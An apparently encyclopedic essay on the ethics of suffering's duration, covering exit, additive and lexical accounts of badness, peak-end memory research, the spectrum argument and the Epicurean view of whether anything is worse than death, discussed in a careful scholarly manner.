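# Temporary suffering, suffering without end, and fates worse than death

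## What the question is and the terms it needs

Suffering varies in how long it lasts as well as in how much it hurts. It may last minutes or decades, and the sufferer may not know when it will stop. Nearly always, though, the sufferer can die, and death ends the suffering if nothing else does. Ethicists compare suffering that will end with suffering that may go on indefinitely, and a sufferer who could die with one who cannot. These comparisons come up in the care of people with incurable illnesses, in arguments about how long a state may detain someone, and in the old theological dispute over eternal punishment. People make a similar comparison when they call something "a fate worse than death", meaning that they think dying now would be better for someone than living through what is coming.

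### Four cases

On 30 September 1811, surgeons in Paris removed the English novelist Frances Burney's right breast without anaesthetic. She described the operation to her sister in *Letter to Esther Burney, Dated 22 March 1812*. She screamed throughout the incision, felt the knife scrape against her breastbone, and thought afterwards that she had fainted twice. The operation took twenty minutes, including the treatment and dressing, which she called "hardly supportable" for pain so acute. She lived for another twenty-nine years, according to NYU's *A Mastectomy*, a medical humanities entry on the letter.

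The physician Cassell (1982), in *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine*, described a 35-year-old sculptor whose breast cancer had spread. The disease weakened the hand she sculpted with, and the treatment changed her face and body. When her thigh bone broke, she had to wait while her doctors disagreed in front of her about whether to pin it. Each time a treatment worked for a while, a new symptom appeared, until she was afraid to hope. She was sure she would die. Perhaps no single hour of this was as bad as Burney's twenty minutes, but the sculptor could not expect ever to be well again.

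A life sentence with no prospect of release is different again. Most days may bring no sharp pain, only confinement and the absence of the life the prisoner wanted, but they continue until the prisoner dies. Conditions can also be far harsher. In *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment*, Méndez (2011), the United Nations Special Rapporteur on torture, relayed a report that a Louisiana prison had kept two men in solitary confinement for 40 years.

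The fourth case, torture with no possibility of dying, has to come from myth. In Aeschylus's *Prometheus Bound* (trans. Herbert Weir Smyth, 1922), Zeus has chained the god Prometheus to a rock. Io, a mortal woman whom Zeus has driven to wander the earth, tells Prometheus that it is better to die once than to suffer all her days. He replies that she would hardly bear his agonies, since fate does not allow him to die and death would have freed him.

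### Intensity, length and the prospect of an end

Intensity is how bad suffering is at a given moment. Burney's was extreme, and the prisoner's may be low on an ordinary day. Duration is how long the suffering lasts for the one who suffers, which can differ from the time on the clock. *S-risks* (2017), a Foundational Research Institute talk on the risk of suffering on a vast scale, retells a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. A man wants to break the will of Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, so he makes time pass faster for her. The duration of her suffering is the many months she spends in solitary confinement, not the few seconds he waits.

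Expecting suffering to end is different from how long it lasts. Two people may both be in pain for a year, though only one knew from the start that it would last a year. Cassell thought this knowledge changes the suffering itself. He distinguished pain from suffering, which he defined as severe distress over events that threaten to break up the person, and he observed that suffering can ease while the pain continues. Doctors can ease it by explaining the source of the pain, changing its meaning for the patient, and showing that they can control it and that "an end is in sight". One of his patients managed her leg pain with small doses of codeine when she thought it was sciatica, but needed much more once she learned that it came from a spreading cancer. He concluded from such cases that suffering has a "temporal element", because the sufferer fears what the pain will become. In these clinical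 observations, patients were given the prospect of an end together with explanation and control, so the observations don't show how much relief the prospect gives by itself.

With those distinctions in place, the main terms are easier to fix.

*Temporary suffering* is suffering that ends while the sufferer still has life left. Burney's operation is a clear example, but five years of illness followed by recovery would also count. Suffering can be temporary in this sense even if it does damage that remains afterwards. For months Burney could not speak of the operation without almost reliving it, and nine months later describing it gave her a headache.

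*Prolonged suffering* lasts a long time, whether or not anyone knows when it will stop. The threshold for "long" is partly a matter of choice. Méndez set it at 15 days for solitary confinement, which he defined as isolation in a cell for 22 to 24 hours a day. He admitted that any such threshold is arbitrary, and chose this one because some of the psychological harm can become irreversible at about that point.

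*Indefinitely prolonged suffering* has no known end date, and it may or may not stop. *Endless suffering* never stops, so its duration is infinite.

People often confuse "indefinite", which means that no one knows when something will end, with "endless", which means that it never will. The Nelson Mandela Rules, the United Nations' minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners, treat uncertainty and length separately. They prohibit both indefinite and prolonged solitary confinement, and define "prolonged" as more than 15 consecutive days. A prisoner who is told that the isolation will last exactly twenty days is therefore in prolonged but not indefinite confinement, while one who is given no release date but comes out on the third day has been in indefinite confinement that was not prolonged. Méndez likewise named greater length and greater uncertainty about length as separate sources of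 harm. He held that not knowing "exacerbates the pain", but did not estimate how much of the damage each one causes.

Human suffering on earth has never been endless, because human beings die. Even Prometheus's suffering is better called "indefinite". He tells Io that his torment has no appointed limit until Zeus falls from power, so he has an event to wait for but no date. If Zeus never fell, the torment would be endless. A soul that knew its punishment was eternal would suffer endlessly, with no uncertainty about how long. Suffering can also feel endless when it isn't. While Burney waited for her surgeons, with nothing left to do but think, two hours "seemed never-ending", but they were over by three o'clock.

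The suffering of the sculptor and the prisoner falls between the definitions of temporary and endless. It is indefinitely prolonged. It will probably stop, but only because they will die.

### Exit

Exit is the sufferer's option to end the suffering by dying. In *The Discourses of Epictetus, with the Encheridion and Fragments*, the Stoic teacher Epictetus compares life to a room with a smoking fire. He will stay if the smoke is moderate and leave if there is too much, and he tells his students always to remember that "the door is open". His translator George Long explained that the phrase means you can die when you please, and added that the Roman writer Pliny had called this power the best thing God gave to human beings amid the sufferings of life.

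One of the oldest arguments about pain and time also relies on exit. Epicurus taught in *Principal Doctrines* that extreme pain lasts only a short while. According to Cicero's *De Finibus*, his followers took comfort in the thought that death ends the greatest pains, slight ones leave many intervals of rest, and we can master those in between, by bearing them if they are tolerable and otherwise leaving life as we would leave a theatre when the play no longer pleases us. On this view, the more intense a pain is, the less time it lasts, and people can choose to die if a lasting pain is still intolerable.

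Cicero rejected this trade-off, answering that some pains are both very great and very long. His example was Philoctetes, the archer of Greek legend who had lain in his cave for ten years with a snakebite that would not heal. The pain occasionally let up, but even then the memory of the last attack and the fear of the next tormented him. Cicero imagined the Epicureans replying that Philoctetes should die. He allowed that death might be best for him, but thought this reply ruined their claim that a wise man always has more pleasure than pain. Both sides assumed that Philoctetes could die, an escape that the immortal Prometheus does not have.

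Suffering that has a fixed end can also lack an exit. In the World English Bible's *Book of Revelation*, locusts torment people for five months, during which the victims look for death and do not find it. None of the four cases has this combination, but it completes a table that sorts suffering by whether an end is in prospect and whether an exit is available. Here, an end is in prospect when the sufferer has good reason to expect that the suffering will be over by a known time and that they will still be alive.

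| | Exit available | No exit |
|---|---|---|
| An end in prospect | The painful operation (Burney) | The five months of torment in Revelation |
| No end in prospect | The long fatal illness (Cassell's sculptor); the life sentence | Torture with no possibility of dying (Prometheus) |

The columns separate people who can die from those who cannot, but exit is harder for some people who can die than for others. Burney could hardly have taken it in the middle of the operation, with seven men around the bed, although she had once told her surgeon that she would far rather have a quick end than a lingering life with the disease. The sculptor was bedbound and depended on other people for nearly everything. Prison staff have duties that make exit harder. Under the United Nations rules, a health professional must see every new prisoner as soon as possible and look for signs of a risk of suicide. Placing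 a case in the left-hand column does not imply that the person would be right to die, or that anyone should help.

Whether exit would benefit a person depends on the *zero level*, the quality of life at which more time alive is neither good nor bad for that person. Time below this level makes the person's life worse, assuming it makes sense to compare living on with being dead. Some philosophers deny that it does.

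### What a word like "terrible" leaves out

All four sufferers could accurately call their situation terrible, but the word would be little help to someone who had to choose between two of the situations or could prevent only one. One person might think Burney's operation was worse than a year in prison, and another might think the opposite. They may agree on every fact and differ only because one is judging by the worst moment and the other by how long the suffering lasts.

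More technical terms can have the same fault. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) divides harms into "endurable" ones, which people can recover from or find ways to cope with, and "terminal" ones, which kill people or irreversibly cripple their chances of the life they aspire to. Its examples of terminal outcomes for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. This grouping suits Bostrom's purpose of picking out irreversible harms, but it leaves open whether the prisoner is better or worse off than the dead. Bostrom also calls this scale "intensity", so his use of the word includes permanence, whereas intensity as defined above refers only to a given moment.

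The Foundational Research Institute extended Bostrom's severity scale to include fates worse than death. Its speaker said that a fatal car crash has terminal severity, and that being tortured for the rest of your life with no chance of escape is "arguably" worse. Many people will agree, but the example combines intense suffering, long duration and no hope of release, so they may not be able to tell which of these led them to agree.

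### The two claims in dispute

One claim is that duration can change what kind of bad outcome suffering is. On this view, suffering that lasts long enough, or never ends, differs in kind from the same suffering cut short, much as a permanent injury differs from a long convalescence. The opposing view is that longer suffering is worse roughly in proportion to the extra time, but doesn't become a different kind of bad outcome however long it lasts.

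The other claim is that the lack of exit makes an outcome worse. Opponents can reply that exit matters only because it can shorten suffering. On their view, two people who suffer equally badly for equally long have fared equally badly, even if only one of them had the option of dying. Anyone who thinks the trapped person fared worse has to explain how the other person benefited from an option they didn't use.

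The table roughly separates the claims. Its columns show whether the sufferer can die, and its rows show whether an end is in prospect. But examples seldom differ in only one respect. Prometheus differs from Burney in both, and his pain may also differ in intensity, so the contrast between them supports neither claim on its own.

The same questions arise for whole civilisations when people try to rank a disaster from which humanity could recover, human extinction, and a future of severe suffering that nobody can end. Researchers who study existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity, or of most of what its future could be) have to make this comparison.

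## How length and intensity combine to make suffering bad

The simplest way to combine length and intensity is to add up the moments. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, listed both among the things that fix the value of a pleasure or a pain in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The economist Francis Edgeworth made the idea mathematical in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), where he treated pleasure as a quantity with two dimensions, intensity and time. For suffering that starts at time 0 and stops at time T, the additive view comes to

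D = ∫₀ᵀ i(t) dt

Here i(t) is the intensity at time t and D is the badness of the whole episode. On a graph of intensity against time, D is the area under the curve.

When the intensity is constant, the integral is intensity multiplied by duration. Thirty days at intensity 1 score 30, and one day at intensity 10 scores 10. By this measure, the month is three times as bad as the day, which would have to reach intensity 30 to be equally bad.

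Many people will think that the day at intensity 10 is worse than the month at intensity 1. They can still hold the additive view, because the sum depends on what the numbers mean. The day scores 10 and the month 30 only if each moment at intensity 10 is ten times as bad as a moment at intensity 1, and ratings on an ordinary pain scale may not be proportional to badness in this way. If badness instead rises with the square of the rating, the day scores 100 and the month still scores 30, so the day is worse even though time counts in the same way. A disagreement about how bad severe pain is can therefore easily be mistaken for a disagreement about duration.

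About time itself the additive view is strict. The order of the better and worse hours makes no difference, and neither does it matter whether they come in one stretch or several. Doubling the length of a constant pain exactly doubles its badness. (A constant pain that never stopped would have no finite total, which causes trouble in arguments about eternal punishment.)

### Views on which later time counts differently

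Someone who rejects the additive view might think that later suffering counts for less, that it counts for more, or that badness jumps once suffering has gone on long enough. The table illustrates each view with a simple rule applied to a pain of constant intensity 1.

| View | Rule used here | 30 days | 60 days | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Every day counts as 1 | 30 | 60 | Doubles the badness |
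| Later time counts less | A day's weight starts at 1 and fades exponentially, losing about 63% every 30 days | 19 | 26 | Multiplies it by 1.4 |
| Later time counts more | A day's weight starts at 1 and grows by 1 every 30 days | 45 | 120 | Multiplies it by 2.7 |
| Badness jumps | Every day counts as 1, with 100 added after day 45 | 30 | 160 | Multiplies it by 5.3 |

If the weight of a day fades, extra time adds less and less. Under the fading rule, the total for a lifetime at intensity 1 never reaches 30, so four days at intensity 10 would be worse. The natural reason to accept this rule is that people get used to things. But a person who has got used to a pain suffers less from it, so i(t) is lower and the additive total already reflects the improvement. Anyone who rejects the additive view has to hold that the sixtieth day matters less than the first even if it feels exactly as bad, and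 it is hard to see why the sufferer should agree.

There are better reasons for the opposite view, that later time counts more. Long suffering exhausts people, wears away their hope and ruins their plans. Exhaustion and lost hope mostly make the later hours feel worse, so an additive sum can include these effects as higher intensity. For example, Cassell's patient needed more codeine once she knew that her leg pain came from a spreading cancer. Ruined plans are harder to include. Missing ten years of work is more likely to end a career than missing a month, but that harm isn't part of any moment of pain, so a sum of momentary suffering leaves it out. Giving the later moments extra weight may still be the wrong way to count it, since the person could lose the same career without feeling any pain.

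With a jump, the effect of doubling the duration depends on whether it carries the sufferer over the line. In the table, going from 30 to 60 days multiplies the badness by more than five, but going from 60 to 120 days multiplies it by less than one and a half. One candidate for such a line is the maximal endurable time that some people report in health surveys, beyond which they would rather have less time in a bad state than more. Méndez's 15-day limit on solitary confinement is a weaker candidate, because he chose it on the grounds that some of the damage can become irreversible at about that point. Lasting damage means more bad time later, which an additive view can also count.

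### The moments of suffering and the life around them

Burney lived for decades after her operation. If she had died as the surgeons finished, her twenty minutes of agony would have been no more painful, but her life would have gone worse because she would have lost the later years and whatever good in them could be set against the pain.

Long suffering raises the same complication even when nobody dies of it, because it takes up time that could have gone well. Suppose an ordinary healthy day is worth 5 on the scale used above. Thirty days at intensity 1 then involve 30 units of pain and 150 of missed good, a total of 180. One day at intensity 10 involves 10 units of pain and 5 of missed good, a total of 15. Counting the missed good makes the month twelve times as bad as the day, rather than three times. The missed good is separate from the suffering, since a person who spent the thirty days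 under general anaesthetic would lose the same 150 without feeling any pain.

To judge how duration affects the badness of suffering, we have to set aside the good experiences that the suffering displaces. *Hedonic value* (Rachels 1998) asks whether five minutes of the worst migraine pain is as bad as a whole day of a mild headache. People might choose the migraine just to get back to normal life sooner, so Rachels stipulated that anyone whose pain lasts less than a day spends the rest of the day unconscious, or in some state that is no better or worse. He also assumed that no one dreads the pain still to come, because people may prefer a short pain in order to stop dreading it. Without these motives, the choice should depend only on intensity and length.

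### How people remember the length of a pain

Psychologists have compared what people report while something hurts with what they say about it afterwards. In the best-known experiment, reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students at the University of California put one hand in cold water for a short trial and the other for a long trial. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way, but the hand then stayed in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still uncomfortable but less so. The experimenters varied which trial came first and told the students to expect a third, for which each could choose which of the first two to repeat.

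Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial. On a meter running from 0 to 14, their average discomfort in that trial was about 8.3 after the first minute and had fallen by 2.65 at the end, to a level the experimenters described as still distinctly unpleasant. The students whose discomfort fell most were the most likely to choose the long trial: 17 of the 21 who reported a drop of two points or more chose it, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief. When the experimenters repeated the test without the meter, in case constant rating had drawn attention to the final moments, 24 of 37 new participants still chose the long trial.

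Most of the students remembered which trial was longer, although six thought the long trial was the shorter one and nine noticed no difference. But they made little use of this when choosing between the trials. The correlation between a student's choice and his judgement of which trial had lasted longer was only 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between his choice and his judgement of overall discomfort was 0.80. Kahneman and his colleagues explained the pattern by a "peak-and-end" rule, which says that people judge a past episode by roughly averaging its worst moment and its last. In earlier work, people were shown a stranger's discomfort ratings, taken five minutes apart. They judged an episode rated 2, 5, 8 and 4 less bad than one rated 2, 5 and 8, although the first included the same discomfort and lasted longer.

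Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman later tested the idea in a hospital. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), they randomly assigned 682 outpatients to an ordinary colonoscopy or one with a gentler ending, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Nobody told the patients which they were getting. Worst pain was about the same in both groups, but patients with the gentler ending reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and afterwards rated the total discomfort lower (4.4 against 4.9 out of 10).

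This trial does not prove that patients prefer a longer procedure, though people often cite it as proof. The modified procedure lasted 27.6 minutes on average and the ordinary one 26.8, a difference that could easily be chance, so the trial tested a softer ending much more than it tested extra length. The better memory also didn't clearly make patients more likely to return. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the modified group and 48% of the ordinary group returned for another colonoscopy, which could also be chance. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors had found. With those adjustments, the modified group's odds of returning were 41% higher.

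Comparing patients whose procedures happened to be long or short is a better test of duration in the same data. Duration had a correlation of only 0.10 with how much discomfort patients remembered. Average pain had a correlation of 0.56, higher than the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33) alone. So patients' overall ratings resembled an average of their pain from moment to moment, which, unlike a sum, need not rise when an episode gets longer.

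Later research has mostly supported this. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 results and found a correlation of 0.581 between people's overall judgements of an experience and its peak and end. Duration had essentially no effect. The average of all the moments predicted the judgements about as well as the peak and end did, so the evidence that people neglect duration is stronger than the evidence that endings matter especially.

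The pattern has limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews research in which the influence of the peak and end weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. When people in three national samples judged a whole day, the best predictor was the average of their feelings weighted by how long each had lasted, and they largely ignored how the day ended. People therefore do use duration to judge how much of a day was bad, but because every day is the same length, these results can't show whether they would judge two bad days to be twice as bad as one. The pain experiments also covered only short episodes, so their results can't be assumed to hold for ten years of illness. The longest colonoscopy in an early study by Kahneman and Redelmeier took 69 minutes, and Kahneman and his colleagues thought that duration might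 well matter for episodes much longer than people expected.

### Whether neglect of duration shows anything about value

Kahneman and colleagues called their students' choice a mistake, not evidence that length contributes little to how bad suffering is. They doubted that any student, after sixty seconds at 14 °C, would turn down a dry towel to keep his hand in slowly warming water. They also held that adding pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse, a principle they called temporal monotonicity. Every view in the table above satisfies this principle, though the views disagree about how much worse extra suffering makes things.

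The students' preference deserves some weight because they had tried both trials, and we usually trust people who have tried both options over people who have only read descriptions. Kahneman and his colleagues saw this difficulty and left open which preference should have authority. But the students also tended to say that the long trial had been less cold at its most extreme moment, though the coldest water was the same temperature in both. Their preference loses much of its authority if it rests on this false belief.

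In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asked whether a doctor should prolong a patient's pain with a milder ending if the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, considered this question for screening procedures, where patients with a less unpleasant memory might be more likely to return and have disease caught early. He concluded that doctors who did this without telling patients would fail to respect their autonomy, but that telling them might spoil the effect. He also argued that a doctor could not excuse the extra pain as a side effect, because it is the means of improving the memory.

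That debate makes sense only if extra minutes of pain are bad, since otherwise nobody would need to justify them. The additive view can even approve of adding them in some cases, because a bad memory may itself be painful. For months, Burney could not speak of her operation without almost reliving it. If a few more minutes of mild pain spare someone months like that, the total suffering goes down. This reasoning counts the pain of remembering, and it doesn't require the patient's verdict on the procedure to be correct.

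So duration neglect mainly helps us decide how far to trust people's judgements of suffering, including those philosophers rely on when they compare very short and very long pains. It provides little evidence about what makes suffering bad.

### The spectrum argument

Most people believe that a slightly milder pain is worse than a sharper one if it lasts much longer. Most also believe that no amount of trivial discomfort is worse than years of torture. Rachels and another philosopher, Larry Temkin, argued that these beliefs conflict with a principle about the word "worse" that nearly everyone takes for granted.

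Rachels imagined a series of 26 possible experiences, each belonging to a single person. A is one year of excruciating agony. B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than B's, and so on, with the duration multiplied by 100 at every step. Z is 10⁵⁰ years of pain only just worse than being unconscious. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes both this series and Temkin's version, which starts with two years of torture and doubles the duration at each step. The last life in Temkin's series contains nothing worse than a hangnail that hurts for a very long time.

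The argument has three premises:

1. For any pain, there is a slightly less intense pain that would be worse because it lasts much longer.
2. A finite number of these slight reductions leads from torture to very mild discomfort.
3. If one thing is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third. Philosophers call this transitivity.

By the first premise, B is worse than A, C is worse than B, and so on down to Z. By transitivity, Z is worse than A, so a long enough hangnail is worse than two years of torture, which almost nobody believes.

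Carlson discusses a gap that Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve had pointed out in the reasoning. Suppose that torture has intensity 10 and a hangnail has intensity 1. If each reduction only halves the remaining distance, the series begins 10, 5.5, 3.25, 2.125 and never reaches 1, much as Achilles never catches the tortoise in Zeno's paradox. Carlson fixes this by making every reduction the same size. Reductions of 0.1 get from 10 to 1 in ninety steps, and the first premise is just as believable for steps of a fixed size. He adds that people can probably distinguish only a finite number of pain levels, in which case the series can't go on for ever.

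Rachels also argued that this is not the old puzzle about baldness, in which removing one hair never makes a man bald and yet removing them all does. Each step here makes the pain noticeably milder and much longer, whereas removing one hair seems to make no difference.

He also offered a shorter series, of nine headaches, which is easier to imagine and turns out to be easier to answer. The first is five minutes of agonising migraine. Each one after that lasts about twice as long as the one before and hurts somewhat less, and the last is a full day of pain slightly worse than unconsciousness. Most of the migraine sufferers he had talked to preferred the day of mild pain. On the additive view they may well be right, and the puzzle disappears. A day is 288 times as long as five minutes, so the migraine is worse only if it is more than 288 times as intense. If it is, the eight reductions in intensity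 can't all be modest. At least one must cut the intensity by a larger factor than it lengthens the pain, and that step makes things better.

The long series can't be answered in the same way. On the additive view, A would be worse than Z only if agony were more than 10⁵⁰ times as intense as mild pain. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has to accept the conclusion or reject one of the premises.

### Accepting that the mild pain is worse

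A defender of the additive view can accept that Z is worse than A. Rachels set out the case for this, though he was arguing against it. The case assumes that a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony, and that a period of pain is exactly as bad as the sum of its parts. It follows that the year of agony is less bad than a million years of mild pain for each three-second piece it contains. Rachels counted 10 billion pieces and so needed 10¹⁶ years. A year actually contains about 10.5 million, so roughly 10¹³ years would be enough. Z is far longer than either figure, so on these assumptions it is worse than A.

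The matching argument is valid, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the additive view, because its second claim is that view. It is mainly useful for showing how little else one has to accept. Anyone who agrees that pains add up, and who would choose three seconds of agony over a million years of a hangnail, must also accept that some length of hangnail is worse than a year of agony.

The defender still has to explain why the conclusion seems so wrong. One explanation is that nobody can imagine 10⁵⁰ years, which is about 10⁴⁰ times the present age of the universe. Rachels replied that he had reflected on the length and still strongly preferred Z, but reflection may not correct this failure of imagination. The students who held their hands in cold water mostly knew which trial was longer and still gave the difference almost no weight.

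*Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity of "better than"* gives a more detailed explanation, which combines the research on remembered pain with a shortcut known as similarity-based decision-making. People who use this shortcut ignore the ways in which two options are nearly alike and decide by the ways in which they differ. A and B hurt almost equally, so people decide between them by length. A and Z differ enormously in intensity, so the shortcut no longer leads people to ignore intensity. Because people judge these pairs differently, their judgments can easily form a cycle.

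This makes the whole set of intuitions look less reliable, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. People may give too little weight to length when they compare A with Z, or too little to intensity when they compare A with B. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation that gives priority to preventing suffering, makes a related point about scope neglect, the tendency to respond too weakly to large quantities. Even if scope neglect affects these comparisons, people don't necessarily underestimate a great deal of mild discomfort relative to extreme suffering, because they may underestimate the extreme suffering too.

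### Giving up transitivity

Rachels kept his judgements about the individual pairs and rejected transitivity. He thought people find transitivity obvious because they picture value as a line, with better things further to the right. He compared this with the picture of time that Einstein overturned, a single line on which any two events are either simultaneous or not. Transitivity fails, on his account, because differences in intensity always matter but matter dramatically more once they are large enough. Length outweighs the small difference in intensity between A and B, but no length outweighs the huge difference between A and Z. In the abstract of an article on the same argument, Rachels (1998) credits Temkin with the underlying principle that morally relevant differences in degree can amount to differences in kind.

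This view has a serious drawback. Suppose somebody faces Z and would pay a penny to swap it for Y, which is less bad, then another penny to swap Y for X, and so on up to A. If they also think that Z is better than A, they will pay once more to swap A for Z, and will be back where they started and 26 pence poorer. Rachels could reply that a sensible person would foresee this and refuse to trade. Even so, nobody could choose among the 26 experiences by asking which are worse, because each would be worse than some other one.

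Rejecting transitivity may not be enough to avoid this conclusion. The argument can instead use the premise that if some length of pain at one intensity is worse than two years of torture, then some greater length at a slightly lower intensity is also worse than two years of torture. Three years of torture are worse than two, so applying this premise repeatedly leads to the conclusion that some length of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. This version doesn't need transitivity because it compares every pain directly with the original two years. One might reject it because it looks much more like the baldness puzzle. But it would be odd to believe that extra length can make up for a small drop in intensity when comparing neighbouring pains, and not when comparing each of them with the torture.

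Hájek and Rabinowicz tried to keep transitivity while explaining why its failure seems so plausible. They developed their answer for a similar puzzle about populations and extended it to other spectrum arguments. They think some steps in such a series lead to something only "almost better" than what came before. Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive and can form cycles. Applied to pain, this would mean that at least one step from A to Z is only almost for the worse. That weakens the first premise without requiring anyone to say that a particular step makes things better.

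### Lexical thresholds

One could also deny the first premise by saying that at some point in the series, no amount of extra time can make up for the drop in intensity. There would then be a lexical threshold, a level of suffering so bad that no amount of milder suffering could be worse. The term "lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which words beginning with A come before words beginning with B, whatever their later letters.

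An obvious objection is that any such threshold looks arbitrary. If it were set at 7 on some scale of intensity, one second at 7.01 would be worse than a million years at 6.99, though the sufferer could hardly tell the two levels apart.

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of suffering, places the threshold where suffering becomes unbearable. In the version described in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, suffering is unbearable when it is so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it, and a single instance is worse than any amount of mild, bearable suffering. This threshold marks a change in the sufferer's own attitude, not just an arbitrary level of intensity. A tiny change in a stimulus, such as the temperature of some water, might push a person from enduring it to not enduring it, which would be a large change for that person.

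This is the best answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it needs more detail. The capacity to consent may fade gradually, which would again leave us having to decide where to draw the line. It also matters when the person consents. Burney agreed to her operation in advance, but she may not have been able to agree to the pain while the knife was in her breast, and a theory based on consent needs a rule for which moment counts. People may also consent to one second of a pain that they would refuse for an hour, which would make the threshold depend partly on length.

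The Center for Reducing Suffering also replies that a threshold can be both abrupt and gradual. A very slightly unpleasant state is only a tiny bit worse than a neutral one, yet almost everyone accepts that no amount of neutral time is as bad as a moment of the unpleasant state. If a lexical difference can separate neighbouring states there, it might also do so between more intense levels of suffering. However, neutral time never adds up to anything bad because each moment contributes nothing, whereas suffering just below a higher threshold is already bad, and more of it is worse. Defenders of such a threshold still need to explain why no amount of that suffering could be as bad as suffering above it.

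Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derived a lexical threshold differently, from assumptions about whole populations. His two main assumptions were that some number of lives spent in torture would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living, and that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. He also assumed transitivity, completeness (of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good) and separability (people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking). From these he derived that a single tortured life outweighs any number of good lives. Mogensen did not endorse this result, and he considered its apparent support for human extinction its greatest drawback.

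His argument concerns how many people suffer, but one of its steps works equally well for how long one person suffers, and there it makes the threshold harder to accept. Suppose that one second of torture is no worse than k years of hangnail pain, for some k, however large. If each second adds its badness independently of the rest, then two years of torture, which is about 63 million seconds, are no worse than 63 million × k years of hangnail pain. Anyone who thinks that two years of torture are worse than *any* length of hangnail pain must therefore think the same of a single second. Many people who feel sure about the two years will hesitate to say this about one second, and would probably choose a second of torture over a million years of hangnail pain.

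They could deny that the seconds are independent, and say that a second of torture is worse after two years of torture than on its own. In population ethics, giving up this kind of independence, called separability, has strange results. Mogensen quotes Derek Parfit's remark that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. It is much less strange for the past to matter within one life, because the same person lives through all of it. This brings back the view that later time counts more, and the question of whether the later seconds count for more or just feel worse.

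They could also deny that every pair of pains can be ranked. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a lexical-threshold view of well-being and extends it to suffering populations and to the lengths of individual lives. Mogensen explains that this kind of theory describes how well someone fares with two numbers, one for what is deeply important and one for what is trivial. In the simplest version, the trivial number matters only when the important numbers are tied. In Nebel's version, the important number settles the comparison on its own only if the difference in it is large enough. If we put torture in the first number and hangnails in the second, two years of torture can be worse than any length of hangnail pain, while one second of torture and a very long period of hangnail pain are unranked. A lexical view can still be additive, because each number adds up over time, but the two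 totals are kept separate.

Mogensen cites Michael Huemer's objection that no lexical view can cover uncertain outcomes without absurdity. If a second of unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of bearable suffering, it may seem that we should accept a certain million years of bearable pain to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of that second. Almost everything people do carries some small chance of agony, including driving to the dentist to have a mild toothache treated. A defender can ignore very small probabilities, but then has to choose another threshold for how small is small enough.

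If a lexical threshold depends on intensity alone, suffering can't cross it just by lasting longer. A hangnail's mild pain would stay below the threshold even if it lasted 10⁵⁰ years. But duration may cause suffering to cross the threshold indirectly, by making it more intense. The Center for Reducing Suffering cautions against judging these cases by the stimulus instead of the state of mind, because a mild stimulus that goes on long enough may eventually cause intense suffering. An itch that someone ignores for a day might be unbearable after a year of broken sleep.

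## What it means for a fate to be worse than death

To call suffering worse than death is to compare living through it with being dead. People can say how bad a year of agony was, but being dead involves no experience to judge. Some philosophers conclude that the comparison makes no sense, and therefore that nobody could ever be better off dead.

### The Epicurean objection

The objection comes from Epicurus, who wrote in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that death "is nothing to us", because while we exist death has not come, and once it comes we no longer exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs it, the argument rests mainly on three premises:

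1. Only a person's experiences are good or bad for that person in themselves.
2. Anything else is good or bad for the person only if it causes such experiences.
3. Being dead is not an experience, and it causes the dead person none.

It follows that being dead is neither good nor bad for the one who has died. (Dying is another matter, since it can hurt.)

Philosophers usually discuss the argument that death can't harm the dead as a cure for the fear of death, but it applies equally to the hope of relief. Pavelich (2020), in *Is it Possible to be Better Off Dead?*, argues that if death can't harm the dead, it can't benefit them either, however badly they were suffering. Someone who dies with a terrible toothache doesn't get relief from it, because the desire for relief disappears with the person. Pavelich also denies that we can put non-existence at zero on a scale of well-being and compare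 a painful life with it, because he holds that non-existence is "not value-neutral, it is value-less".

An Epicurean can still say that a year of agony is bad for the person who lives through it. In *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan (1988) noted a parallel oddity that, if Epicurus is right, continuing to live can be good for someone even though death isn't bad for them. Suffering therefore matters just as much if the objection is right, but we can't say that death would have been better for the sufferer.

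### Comparing two whole lives

The usual reply rejects the second premise, because an event can be good or bad for us through what it prevents. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, describes an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental state of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, yet he has suffered a catastrophe because of the life he has lost. Preventing something bad can benefit us in the same way. An anaesthetic would have been good for Burney even if it had given her no pleasure.

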